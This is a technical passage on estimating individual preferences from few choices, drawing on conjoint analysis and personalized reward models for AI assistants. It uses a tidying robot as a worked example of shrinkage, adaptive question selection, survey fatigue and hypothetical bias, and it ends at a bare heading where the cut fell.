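A normal approximation shows how the two levels combine. Suppose the average owner gives untouched papers a part-worth of 0.6, with a variance of 0.25 across owners. The tidying robot's owner, whose true part-worth is 1.8, has answered a few questions. Her answers alone give an estimate of 1.6, with a sampling variance of 0.75. The weight on her own estimate is

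k = population variance / (population variance + sampling variance) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

and the combined estimate is

(1 − k) × 0.6 + k × 1.6 = 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85

Statisticians call this pull toward the average "shrinkage", and it weakens as she gives more answers. If more answers cut the sampling variance to 0.25 and the estimate from her answers alone stays at 1.6, then k rises to 0.5 and the combined estimate rises to 1.1.

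Under the logit model, each answer about the papers adds at most 0.25 to the reciprocal of the sampling variance. Even if her other part-worths were already known, the robot would need at least six answers about papers to reach a variance of 0.75, and at least sixteen to reach 0.25.

Shrinkage helps because estimates from a few answers are so noisy. In this example, the average squared error across all owners after six answers is 0.75 when the robot uses only each owner's answers. It is 0.25 with a pooled model, which ignores the answers and assumes that everyone is average, and 0.19 with shrinkage (hierarchical Bayes). At this stage, shrinkage is only a little better than the pooled model. After sixteen answers, the first two methods both have an error of 0.25, and shrinkage halves it to 0.125.

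Shrinkage differs between attributes because Σ holds a separate variance for each. In Bıyık's driving task, hierarchical Bayes would stay close to the average for avoiding collisions, because people largely agreed on it, and would rely more on the individual's answers for lane-keeping. Nobody would have to specify this difference in advance.

### Machine-learning rivals on conjoint data

In 2004, Chapelle and Harchaoui's standard implementation of sampling took an average of 19 minutes to run 12,000 rounds, so they tried two faster methods.

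One keeps the shrinkage but drops the sampling. It assumes that all part-worths vary equally and independently across people, and it looks for the single most probable set of values by minimizing

the sum over people of [−log P(person i's answers) + ‖wᵢ − α‖²]

The second term penalizes part-worths that are far from the average. This took 1.8 seconds. Chapelle and Harchaoui note that a method by Charles Micchelli and Massimiliano Pontil leads to a very similar optimization. Theodoros Evgeniou, Pontil and Olivier Toubia developed an approach of this kind for conjoint data in 2007.

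The other method uses a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin. For choice data, it searches for small part-worths that score each chosen product above the rejected ones by a fixed margin. It also fits these part-worths to other respondents' choices, but gives errors on those choices less weight than errors on the person's own.

With 100 simulated consumers who answered four questions each, the support vector machine recovered part-worths about as accurately as the fast approximation and slightly better than full hierarchical Bayes. On the eleven real surveys, however, it mispredicted 36% of choices on average, compared with 32% for the fast approximation and 30% for full hierarchical Bayes. Full hierarchical Bayes was more accurate than the support vector machine on eight surveys, tied on one and was less accurate on two.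 It was more accurate than the fast approximation on five surveys and less accurate on five, but on one survey it mispredicted only 25% of choices while the fast approximation mispredicted 40%. A method can look better on simulated consumers than on real ones, perhaps because simulated consumers behave exactly as the designer's model assumes.

Neural networks address a different weakness, the assumption that part-worths add up. *ConjointNet* predicted 78.9% of choices in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, while a linear conjoint model predicted 71.9%. For choices between cars, the figures were 68.8% and 61.8%. On the cars, however, the two models ranked chosen options above rejected ones almost equally well when no cut-off between "yes" and "no" was set, so part of that gain may come from a better cut-off. The comparison suggests that interactions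 between attributes matter. But because the linear model used the same part-worths for everyone, the comparison does not suggest that a neural network would beat hierarchical Bayes at estimating one person's tastes. The Moral Machine dataset also has about 15 million records, far more than a robot will ever get from its owner.

### Personalized reward models

The developers of AI assistants have mostly used pooled models. They train one reward model on everybody's comparisons and then train the assistant to score well on it. Li and colleagues prove that if a majority and a minority disagree, the pooled model's predictions are further from the minority's preferences, and that the gap grows with the size of the majority. Several groups have since proposed personalized reward models, and many of these share a formula:

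reward for person i = λᵢ₁ × score₁ + λᵢ₂ × score₂ + …

A neural network learns the scores from many people's comparisons, and each score might capture something like formality or conciseness. Only the weights λ are estimated separately for each person, which reduces the number of unknowns per person. This is a conjoint model that learns its own list of attributes. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that more than six scores brought little improvement when each user gave 40 answers. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea inside the reward model, where each user's adjustment is a shared matrix multiplied by a personal one.

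Having fewer unknowns does not by itself shrink estimates toward a default, and these methods differ in what they assume about a person who has given few answers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits each new user's weights by maximum likelihood. It requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which prevents runaway estimates but does not pull them toward those of the typical person. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. With few answers, this pulls a user's estimates toward no preferences at all, whereas hierarchical Bayes would pull them toward average preferences.

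Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, comes closer. It gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model reads before the user's prompt. In one version, this is a shared embedding plus a personal offset, much as a person's part-worths are α plus a deviation. In another, it is a weighted combination of shared components. A new user gets the shared embedding. But the training objective contains no penalty on large offsets and no estimate of how much people vary, so nothing in it determines how much weight to give a user's few answers.

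All three methods represent a user's tastes with a single best estimate, so they leave out the uncertainty that hierarchical Bayes would provide. Shenfeld and colleagues calculate uncertainty, but only to choose the next question.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), is much closer to hierarchical Bayes, though it uses different terms. It gives each user a hidden vector z and assumes that these vectors follow a prior distribution. A neural network takes the user's answers and outputs a normal distribution over z, and training penalises distributions that are far from the prior. This network replaces the sampling used in hierarchical Bayes. After training on many users, it can turn a new user's answers into an approximate posterior in one step.

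This shortcut can fail. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when each user gives little data, the reward model may learn to ignore z. Everyone then gets the same rewards, as they would with complete shrinkage or a pooled model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the variational approach with shared scores. Its network turns each answer into a normal distribution and averages these distributions, weighting each by the reciprocal of its variance. The same rule gave 0.85 and 1.1 in the tidying example. The model learns its prior, a mixture of several normal distributions, from all its users.

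Shen and colleagues keep the full posterior but drop the hierarchy. They sample one user's weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo, with a fixed prior that favours no score over another. They don't use other users' preferences, so a user who has said little gets equal weights, whether or not such weights are typical.

### Results by number of answers

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play users with two traits each, such as a preference for concise responses. The simulated users preferred personalized responses to the original model's 77% of the time after giving 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. With the same users, Poddar and colleagues' method rose from 78% to 80% and then stopped improving. Poddar and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, including one that had to learn in which of five places a user wanted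 a bowl. The method usually found the right place, while pooled models could not adapt to the user.

The table shows how often reward models correctly predicted which of two responses a new user would prefer. The real users are annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries.

| Test by | Users | Answers per new user | Method | Personalized | Pooled |
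|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 1,000 simulated | 9 | LoRe | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| Bose and colleagues | 20 real annotators | 50 | LoRe, scores trained on 100 examples per earlier annotator | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| Bose and colleagues | 20 real annotators | 50 | LoRe, scores trained on 150 examples per earlier annotator | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Bose and colleagues | 643 real PRISM participants | about 4 | LoRe | 71.0% | 61.0% |
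| Lee and colleagues | real PRISM participants | a handful | LoRe | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | real PRISM participants | a handful | their own | 61.6% | 60.2% |

The simulated users are much easier to predict, partly because each one's preferences are a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, which is the form LoRe assumes. Recent work still relies on such users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method on three benchmarks, and all three either simulate users or construct their preferences from ratings of response quality.

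Results for real people are mixed. With four answers per person, Bose and colleagues report a gain of ten percentage points over the pooled model, which would be remarkable if it replicated. When Lee and colleagues ran the same method on PRISM, the gain disappeared. They used a different underlying language model, so this is not an exact replication, but the gain clearly depends on details of the set-up. Lee and colleagues' own method improved on the pooled model for PRISM by only 1.4 points. Among the Reddit annotators, the benefit of personalizing fell from about six points to about two when the pooled model had more data.

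The shrinkage example would predict small gains for people who have answered only a few questions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants and likewise found only marginal gains from personalized fine-tuning over fine-tuning on everyone's preferences.

Shenfeld and colleagues had a more encouraging result with 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred personalized responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). But they did not test responses optimized for the average volunteer, so some of the improvement may come from qualities that nearly everyone liked.

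Tracking uncertainty seems to improve calibration more than accuracy. On PRISM, the pooled model's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 8.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 for Lee and colleagues' method. A robot could use such probabilities to decide when to ask before acting.

Shen and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates in simulations where their model and prior were correct. Intervals meant to contain the true weights 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But intervals based on the prior alone were about as wide and contained the true weights about as often. There were 16 to 29 weights to estimate, and 25 answers barely narrowed the range of plausible values.

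In the same study, the more cautious estimates did not lead to better outputs. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the posterior means varied less across samples of answers than the maximum-likelihood estimates did. Yet the simulated users preferred the responses based on the posterior means only 28% of the time for medical summaries, 45% for image captions and 43% for stories. The users had strong, distinctive tastes, which a prior centred on equal weights may have understated. Shen and colleagues also used the weights to blend several specialised models, and accurate weights do not guarantee the best blend.

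### Owners unlike the reference population

Shrinkage minimizes the average error across a population, but it can increase the error for an individual owner. The robot's owner values having her papers left alone at 1.8, far more than the average owner does. Suppose the robot knows her other part-worths and must choose between a loud, slow run that leaves the papers alone, worth 1.8 to her, and a quiet, fast one that moves them, worth 1.6. It will move them whether it estimates the value of leaving them alone at 0.85 or at 1.1, because both are below 1.6. After six answers, shrinkage increases the expected squared error for owners who, like her, are more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean. If part-worths are normally distributed, that is about one owner in forty.

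The uncertainty estimate is also misleading in her case because it is based on the same population. The 90% interval around 0.85 runs from 0.14 to 1.56 and does not include her true value. Shen and colleagues similarly found that their intervals became less reliable in some settings when they altered the prior.

Getting one owner in forty wrong may be acceptable if the reference population resembles the people who own the robot. But a manufacturer might estimate α and Σ from paid testers who tidy their desks before the test, then sell the robot to academics who keep messier ones. Most owners would then be unusual relative to the testers, and shrinkage would pull the estimates for nearly all of them in the wrong direction.

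One reply is to replace the single normal distribution with a mixture. Suppose 90% of owners belong to a group with an average of about 0.47, and the other 10% to a group of paper-lovers with an average of 1.8. With a variance of 0.09 inside each group, the overall mean and variance are still 0.6 and 0.25. If the owner's own estimate stays at 1.6, the two priors give these results:

| Answers about papers (at least) | Single normal prior | Mixture prior |
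|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| 40 | 1.31 | 1.53 |

The mixture doesn't help at first, because six noisy answers can't show which group she belongs to and most people are in the larger one. It helps once the robot has enough answers to tell which group she is in, provided the reference population includes people like her.

Lee and colleagues' results support mixtures to some extent. When they replaced their mixture prior with a single normal distribution, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.7% for simulated users and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM. The algorithm in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) assigns each person to a single group, the one whose reward model best fits her answers, without considering how common that group is. After six answers, it would correctly put the tidying robot's owner among the paper-lovers,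 but 81% of the people with the same estimate would belong to the other group.

A second reply is to let the population mean depend on covariates, which are facts about the owner that predict her tastes. If owners who work at home have an average of 1.4 for papers, and vary as much as owners in general, the robot's estimate after six answers would be 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.45. P-RLHF does something similar for chatbots by giving the language model a new user's description of herself along with the shared embedding. Covariates help only as far as they predict preferences, and they create new exceptions, such as an owner who works in an office but does her accounts at home, for whom the robot would start from the wrong average.

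The remaining reply is to ask more questions, since enough answers will overcome any prior that does not rule out the truth, but the number needed can be large. In the choice above, the robot will leave the papers alone only if its estimate exceeds 1.6. With the single normal prior, reaching that estimate would take more than 80 answers only about papers, even if her own estimate had settled at the true value of 1.8.

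## Which questions to ask, and how many

The figure of 80 answers about papers is a best case, because it assumes every question is as informative as the logit model allows. A robot learns less from most questions. Marketing researchers and roboticists have both looked for more informative questions, and some of their rules for choosing them are the same.

### What makes an answer informative

When there are two options, the amount an answer reveals about one part-worth depends on p, the probability that the owner picks the first option, and on d, the difference between the options on that attribute:

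information = p(1 − p) × d²

A small change in the part-worth changes p, the probability of choosing one option over the other, at a rate of p(1 − p) × d, where d is the difference between the options on that attribute. This rate is highest when p is 50%. The variance of the answer, p(1 − p), is also highest there. Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information from one answer, p(1 − p) × d². When d is one unit, a 50-50 question yields 0.25 and a 90-10 question yields 0.09. The sampling variance of the estimated part-worth is one divided by the total information from all the answers.

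The tidying robot can ask about papers in several ways. Suppose it already knows all the owner's part-worths except the one for papers, and one of the two runs in each question is always loud and slow and leaves the papers alone.

| The other run moves the papers and is | Chance she picks the run that leaves them alone | Information per answer | Answers needed for a sampling variance of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
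| equally loud and slow | 86% | 0.12 | 33 |
| quiet but equally slow | 69% | 0.21 | 19 |
| quiet and fast | 55% | 0.25 | 17 |

The first question needs almost twice as many answers as the third because its outcome is so predictable, even though it looks like the cleanest test. The third approach offers options that are about equally attractive, which marketing researchers call utility balance. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2008) cites both theoretical and empirical evidence that utility balance makes questionnaires more efficient.

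Balance alone is not enough. Two identical runs would be perfectly balanced, but d would be zero. And if the robot doesn't yet know the other part-worths, it learns from the third question only how papers compare with quiet and speed together. To separate the three, the robot has to ask questions that trade them off in different combinations.

The robot also can't tell which questions are balanced until it knows the part-worths it is asking about. Survey designers used to get around this by assuming that all part-worths were zero, which makes every question 50-50 under that assumption. Later they took average part-worths from a pretest and balanced the questions for the typical respondent. That doesn't help much with the robot's owner, who is far from typical.

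### Polyhedral questions

In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) proposed adapting each question to the respondent's earlier answers. Their method treats each answer as ruling out some of the part-worths she might have.

Suppose the robot knows that a short run is worth 0.6 to the owner, but knows only that the part-worths of quiet and of untouched papers each lie between 0 and 2. On a graph with one of these part-worths on each axis, the possible pairs of values fill a square. The robot offers her a choice between a loud run that leaves the papers alone and a quiet run of the same length that moves them. If she picks the loud run, papers matter more to her than quiet, and the robot can discard the half of the square where the opposite is true.

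Either of two follow-up questions would cut the remaining triangle almost exactly in half. One asks whether papers are worth more to her than quiet and speed together, and the other asks whether quiet is worth more than speed. The first question's cut runs parallel to the triangle's longest side, so a "no" would leave a long thin strip. The robot would then know that the two part-worths are similar, but not whether both are near 0 or both near 2. The second question is better because its cut crosses the longest side.

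A real study has many more part-worths, and the region that remains is a many-dimensional solid called a polyhedron. The method repeats four steps:

1. Find the centre of the region and its longest axis. An exact calculation would keep the respondent waiting, so the software approximates the region with an ellipsoid.
2. Find the two points where the axis meets the edge of the region. They represent two people who fit all the answers so far but have very different tastes.
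3. For each of these people, find the product they would choose on a fixed budget if each feature cost what it is worth to someone at the centre. Someone at the centre would then find the two products about equally attractive.
4. Ask the respondent to choose between the products, and discard the part of the region that her answer rules out.

Toubia and his co-authors call this choice balance, to distinguish it from utility balance. The software can't predict the answer, but the respondent is rarely indifferent, because her own part-worths are seldom exactly at the centre. The researchers saw no sign of fatigue when 354 potential students answered 12 such questions about executive education.

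They also simulated people who chose 16 times among four products, and used hierarchical Bayes to predict further choices. When the simulated people made few errors and had similar tastes, 76.1% of predictions were correct with polyhedral questions, compared with 75.0% with random questions and 66.8% with one fixed questionnaire. When they made few errors but had varied tastes, polyhedral and random questions did equally well. Polyhedral questions had a larger advantage when the researchers estimated each person's part-worths from her own answers alone. In the group with similar tastes, 70.4% of predictions were then correct with polyhedral questions and 63.2% with random ones. A robot without data on other owners would also have to rely on one person's answers, so it has more to gain from choosing its questions well.

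When the simulated people made many errors, polyhedral questions were often worse than simpler designs. Abernethy and colleagues explain that after one wrong answer, the method permanently discards the part of the region of possible part-worths that contains the true ones. In their simulation, polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few questions. The repeated questions in Clayton and colleagues' political surveys imply an error rate of about 13%, and at that rate the chance of at least one error in ten answers is 76%.

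Abernethy and colleagues kept the two main principles, balance and asking where uncertainty is greatest, but replaced the hard cuts with a penalized estimate that doesn't have to fit every answer. They tested it on 500 people choosing digital cameras, with 125 for each of four ways of selecting questions. Their method scored best on eight of twelve measures of predictive accuracy and was never significantly worse than the others. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) also revised the polyhedral method to allow for response errors.

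### Adaptive surveys in commercial use

Commercial adaptive choice-based conjoint, sold by Sawtooth Software, adapts to the respondent in a different way. It takes her through three stages.

1. She builds her ideal product by picking the level she wants for each attribute.
2. The program shows her products similar to that one, and she marks each as a possibility or not. If she keeps rejecting products with a certain level, the program asks whether that level is unacceptable. If she says yes, it stops showing products that have it.
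3. The products she would consider compete in a tournament. She picks the best from a small group, and the winners meet in later rounds until one is left.

The second stage could be useful to a robot. If the owner turns down every run that moves her papers, the robot can ask whether moving them is ever acceptable. A "no" might replace dozens of comparisons. But that answer is a rule rather than a part-worth, and she may be overstating it. She might still want the robot to move her papers away from a leaking window, for example.

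### How robots choose their queries

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced a method called volume removal to robotics in 2017. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, describe it as the state of the art they set out to improve. The robot considers many possible sets of weights and calculates how probable each answer is, averaged over all of them. It then picks the query that minimizes

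the sum over answers of (average probability of that answer)²

With two options, the sum of squares is smallest when each answer has an average probability of 50%. Toubia and colleagues used the same sum in 2004 to justify choice balance. In their version, an answer's average probability is the share of the region where it would be correct. The two criteria would be identical if people never made errors.

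Researchers in the two fields seem to have taken little notice of each other's work on choosing questions. Abernethy and colleagues, in a computer science journal, point out that researchers had also used utility balance in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples. Bıyık and colleagues do not discuss conjoint analysis in their review of earlier work on learning rewards from demonstrations and rankings.

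Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal has a serious flaw, which is that a query whose options are all identical is among its best possible choices, because every answer is then equally probable. Volume removal selects queries for a balanced p in the information formula, without taking d into account. Polyhedral selection is less prone to this problem because it starts from two people with different tastes and designs a product for each.

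An example with two possible owners shows the difference. Both value quiet at 1.0 and speed at 0.6, but one values untouched papers at 1.8 and the other doesn't care about them. The robot assigns each owner a probability of 0.5.

| Query | Owner who cares about papers picks the first run | Owner who doesn't care picks it | Sum of squares (lower is better) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
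| Two runs that differ only in the robot's starting corner | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| A loud run that leaves the papers alone, or a quiet one that moves them | 69% | 27% | 0.501 | 0.13 bits |

Volume removal slightly prefers the first query, although the answer can't tell the robot anything. The last column shows the criterion that Bıyık and colleagues propose instead:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the owner's own uncertainty about it

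Both terms are entropies, measured in bits, and the second term is averaged over the possible owners. In the first query, neither the robot nor the owner can predict the answer, so the terms cancel. In the second query, the robot is still almost completely unsure, but either possible owner would have a fairly clear preference. Even this good question yields only 0.13 bits, out of a maximum of one bit for a two-option answer.

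In simulations of four robot tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, the robot learned the weights faster from questions chosen by information gain than from those chosen by volume removal. This was still true when the simulated users could also answer "about equal", which stops volume removal from favouring questions with identical options. People who answered both kinds of question also found the information-gain questions easier.

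Information gain favours easy questions and utility balance favours hard ones because the two criteria suit different stages of learning. At first the robot considers very different owners possible, so it can find questions whose answers it can't predict but that each of those owners would find easy. As its belief narrows, information gain becomes proportional to p(1 − p) × d², and the two criteria agree. By then, the robot can predict the owner's answer unless she is nearly indifferent. An adaptive robot's questions therefore tend to get harder as it learns.

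Bıyık and colleagues also propose that the robot stop asking when no remaining question offers enough information to justify the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes. This rule is optimal under their model, but someone must decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the owner's time.

They also prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before asking questions, since it can then use the demonstrations to choose its questions. With one demonstration and 10 queries, their simulated robots learned as much as they did from 20 to 35 queries without a demonstration. But on a robot-arm task where good demonstrations were hard to give, three demonstrations were worse than one. The commercial surveys follow a similar order, since the product a respondent builds in the first stage serves as her demonstration.

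### Do adaptive questions bias the estimates?

Sawtooth's older program, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, asks respondents to rate how strongly they prefer one product to another. The program picks the pair that is most nearly equal according to its current estimates. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) reports that the program accounted for 37% of the company's sales in 2001 and that it biases part-worths upwards.

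They compare the cause to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Of all the pairs the program could show, the one that looks closest to equal probably looks that way partly because of errors in earlier answers. The respondent's actual preference is therefore usually stronger than predicted, so the program raises its estimates. Statisticians call this an endogeneity bias, because the choice of question depends on earlier errors.

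Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people choosing features for a laptop bag. The program overestimated the smallest part-worth by 18% and the largest by 12%. Because small part-worths grew more in proportion, the ratios between part-worths were also wrong. People who would pay $150 for the most valuable feature, a protective boot, appeared willing to pay only $142. A company that could add the boot for $145 would have wrongly left it out. The bias disappeared when the researchers kept the same questions but drew new errors, so that the choice of questions no longer depended on the errors. In most cases the bias is modest, and they say choice questions or polyhedral methods can reduce it.

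Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that Bayesian analysis can ignore the problem. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood function contains all the relevant information in the data about a model's parameters. After two questions, the probability of everything that happened, given the owner's part-worths w, is

P(answer 1 | question 1, w) × P(question 2 | question 1, answer 1) × P(answer 2 | question 2, w)

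The robot chooses its second question based on her first answer, not on w, so the middle factor is the same for every w and cancels when the robot applies Bayes' rule. The robot ends up with the same belief as if it had fixed both questions in advance and she had given the same answers.

Hauser and Toubia ask how far off estimates would be on average if we repeated the whole survey many times, while Liu and his co-authors ask what to believe after one survey, given its answers. A robot with one owner is in the second situation. If it updates a belief by Bayes' rule, as Bıyık's does, it can choose each question based on earlier answers without having to correct for this.

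This holds only if the robot's calculation includes everything that influenced its choice of questions. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, which also covers recommender systems, concludes that the bias is no concern when the starting point does not depend on the person's preferences and the estimation uses all the data. A robot could easily break the second condition. Suppose the owner often stops loud runs, so the robot asks her mostly about noise. If it then estimates her weights from her answers alone, it leaves out the behaviour that determined the questions. Guevara and Hess (2019) describe the same problem in surveys whose questions are based on people's real purchases or trips, and warn that ignoring the link makes the estimates inconsistent, which means more data will not correct them. Robots that delete old answers to save memory run a similar risk.

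The reply also takes the choice model as given, so it offers no protection against a misjudged β or a missing feature.

### When more questions make predictions worse

All these methods assume that the owner answers the twentieth question the same way as the first. In simulations this is true by design. Toubia and colleagues' estimates were about 25% more accurate after 16 questions than after 8, and about 12% more accurate after 24 than after 16. But Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (2022) that as real people learn a survey's format, they find quicker ways of answering, which may have little to do with how they choose elsewhere.

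The first study gave 300 people 32 choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The amounts and delays were hidden in boxes that opened under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could see what people looked at. On average, people opened 8.9 boxes for the first question and 4.9 for the last. They also shifted from examining each option as a whole to comparing the two options on one attribute, either amount or delay. When the same delays appeared in hours instead of days, people increasingly compared delays and were less willing to wait.

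The second and third studies tested whether more questions improved predictions. In both, people answered 20 adaptive questions about money and time, and the researchers estimated each person's patience after every question. In one study of 1,308 people, the estimates best predicted a different set of money choices after seven or nine questions, depending on the aspect of patience measured, and then got worse. Predictions of self-reported behaviour, such as smoking and flossing, stopped improving after about six questions. In the other study, predictions of 417 people's credit scores levelled off after about seven questions.

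In the fourth study, 70 people took a survey of 20 questions, each asking them to choose among four laptops, while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked at 77% of the available information on the first question and 61% on the last, and concentrated on fewer attributes as they went on. They also made a separate choice among six laptops, and one person drawn at random received a laptop they had chosen. For people who made this separate choice after the survey, the model gave the laptop they picked an average probability of 69% when it used only the first six survey questions, and a lower one when it used more. For people who made it before the survey, the average probability peaked at 56%, when the model used only the first three questions.

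These results are evidence that more answers don't always help, but seven isn't a general limit. Predictions got significantly worse only when the outcome was another choice in the same study. For credit scores and reported behaviour, the extra questions didn't help, but they weren't clearly harmful. In the laptop study, everyone saw the same questions in the same order, so a few unhelpful questions in the second half could produce a similar pattern. In the studies of patience, the questions became harder as the software adapted to people's answers, which may have caused more errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that the laptop questions did not adapt.

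If people adapt to a format, changing it might delay the decline. Li and colleagues suggest varying the format, adding filler questions or taking breaks, but they did not test whether any of these keeps predictions accurate. In the first study, some participants switched from days to hours, or the other way round, halfway through, and their shift towards comparing single attributes continued at about the same rate as everyone else's. This is only weak evidence against varying the format, because a change of units is a very mild variation and the study did not measure how well the answers predicted anything else. Paying people according to their answers was not a complete remedy either, since the decline occurred even in the laptop choices, which had real consequences.

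### Spreading questions over months

A survey company has perhaps twenty minutes with each respondent, but a home robot or an AI assistant could ask one question an evening. At that pace, it would collect the 80 answers about papers in less than three months. The evidence gives some reason to think that spacing out the questions would work better than asking them all at once, but this is an inference. Li and colleagues' participants adapted within a single session, and no study described here spread its questions over weeks.

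Spacing out the questions should give the owner less opportunity to develop shortcuts. It would also let the robot ask about runs it is about to make, with that day's papers on the desk, so the questions would be closer to the decisions it needs to predict. The robot would lose nothing by waiting, since it can store its belief and still choose each question by information gain. If it does ask several questions in a row, it could treat the later answers as less reliable by assuming a lower β for them. The stopping rule would then end the session earlier, because less reliable answers give less information per question.

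An owner's tastes may change over three months, so the robot should give old answers less weight, and some of the 80 answers would be out of date before the last one arrived. She may also adapt to the robot and get into the habit of tapping the left-hand option to dismiss its questions.

Some adaptation could even be useful. Li and colleagues note that people also develop shortcuts for real decisions they make often, such as when to pay extra for organic food. They suggest that later survey answers might therefore predict such decisions better. Living with a robot that tidies every evening is a similarly repeated experience. A manufacturer could test the effect of pacing by having some robots ask ten questions on the first day and others ask one a week for ten weeks, then comparing how well each group predicts which runs its owners will interrupt.

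## Hypothetical choices compared with choices that have consequences

Even if the tidying robot chooses its questions well and spaces them out so that its owner answers carefully, she may say that she doesn't mind a 40-minute run, because she doesn't have to sit through one to answer. To measure how much this matters, marketing researchers have given some people hypothetical choices and others similar choices in which they could actually receive and pay for a product.

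### How much people overstate

Most of these measurements are of willingness to pay, the highest price a person would pay for something. Researchers can measure it directly by asking people to name that price. They can also estimate it indirectly from a conjoint study in which price is an attribute and buying nothing is an option. The estimate is the price at which the product's estimated utility falls to that of buying nothing.

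To learn what a consumer would really pay, researchers need a procedure that can cost her money. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, she names a price, and then another price is drawn at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she must buy at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy. If a toaster is worth €30 to her, her best option is to name €30. If she names €35, she may have to pay €33 for it, and if she names €25, she may miss the chance to buy it for €28.

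Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product. On average, the hypothetical figure was 21% higher, though it was lower in 16 of the 115 comparisons.

The meta-analysis found that indirect methods, such as conjoint analysis, overstate more than direct questions do. Many marketing researchers nevertheless prefer conjoint analysis, because choosing among products resembles shopping and draws less attention to the price. The table shows how much overstatement the meta-analysis's statistical model predicts for different kinds of study. Convenience goods are things people buy without much searching, and specialty goods are things they make a special effort to find.

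| Type of study | Direct question | Indirect method |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience goods | 9% | 19% |
| Specialty goods | 28% | 40% |
| Convenience goods, only students taking part | −2% | 7% |
| Convenience goods, practice rounds before the real measurement | 33% | 46% |

Only 30 of the 115 comparisons used an indirect method, so the ten-point gap is less certain than the overall average. The last row shows that the size of the bias depends on how researchers measure the real price as well as how they ask the hypothetical question.

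Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest that people's first choices in a survey may be partly arbitrary, and that people then keep their later choices consistent with them. Their answers would look like stable preferences without reflecting what the product is worth to them. A robot that repeated questions to check its owner's reliability would not detect this problem.

The 21% figure applies to things people buy for themselves. The bias was larger across 462 estimates from 87 economic valuation studies, in which people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of two. Some of those studies covered public goods, for which an earlier meta-analysis had found more bias than for private goods.

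A run seldom costs a robot's owner money, but it takes time, makes noise and can leave her with trouble finding her papers. Her part-worths are 1.0 for a quiet run and 0.6 for one that is 20 minutes shorter. If every extra minute bothers her equally, she would accept about 33 extra minutes for a quiet run. Suppose she overstates this by 21% when the question is hypothetical. The robot will then estimate that she would accept 40 minutes, and will choose a quiet run that takes 37 minutes longer even though she would prefer the shorter, noisy one. Unlike a difference in scale, this error changes the ratio between two part-worths, so it can lead the robot to choose the wrong run. The 21% is only a guess at the size of the error, because the studies measured overstatement in money, not minutes.

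### How researchers make survey answers count

Incentive alignment means arranging a survey so that the answers affect what the respondent receives. The simplest way is the Direct mechanism. The respondent gets a sum of money and answers all the choice tasks, and then a computer draws one task at random. She receives the product she picked in that task, pays its price out of the money and keeps the rest. Any task could be drawn, and her choice in one task doesn't change what she would receive if another were drawn, so she has no reason to pick anything but the option she wants.

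The Direct mechanism requires the researcher to have every product in the survey available. This may be impossible when there are thousands of products, so some researchers use the RankOrder mechanism instead. They prepare a secret list of at least two real products. After the survey, they estimate the respondent's part-worths, use them to rank the products on the list, and give her the top one. She can't tailor her answers to a list she hasn't seen, so her best approach is to help the researchers estimate her preferences correctly. However, she can't see how her answers lead to the reward, so she may answer less carefully. The reward also depends on how accurate the estimates are.

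A personal robot could use either mechanism. If it asks the owner to choose between two runs and then carries out the one she picked, it uses the Direct mechanism. If it estimates her weights from her answers and then plans its own runs, it uses something very close to RankOrder, with the runs possible that evening as the list. Any robot that acts on what it learns therefore gives its owner some incentive to answer truthfully, provided she understands that her answers affect its behaviour.

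### Whether consequences improve predictions

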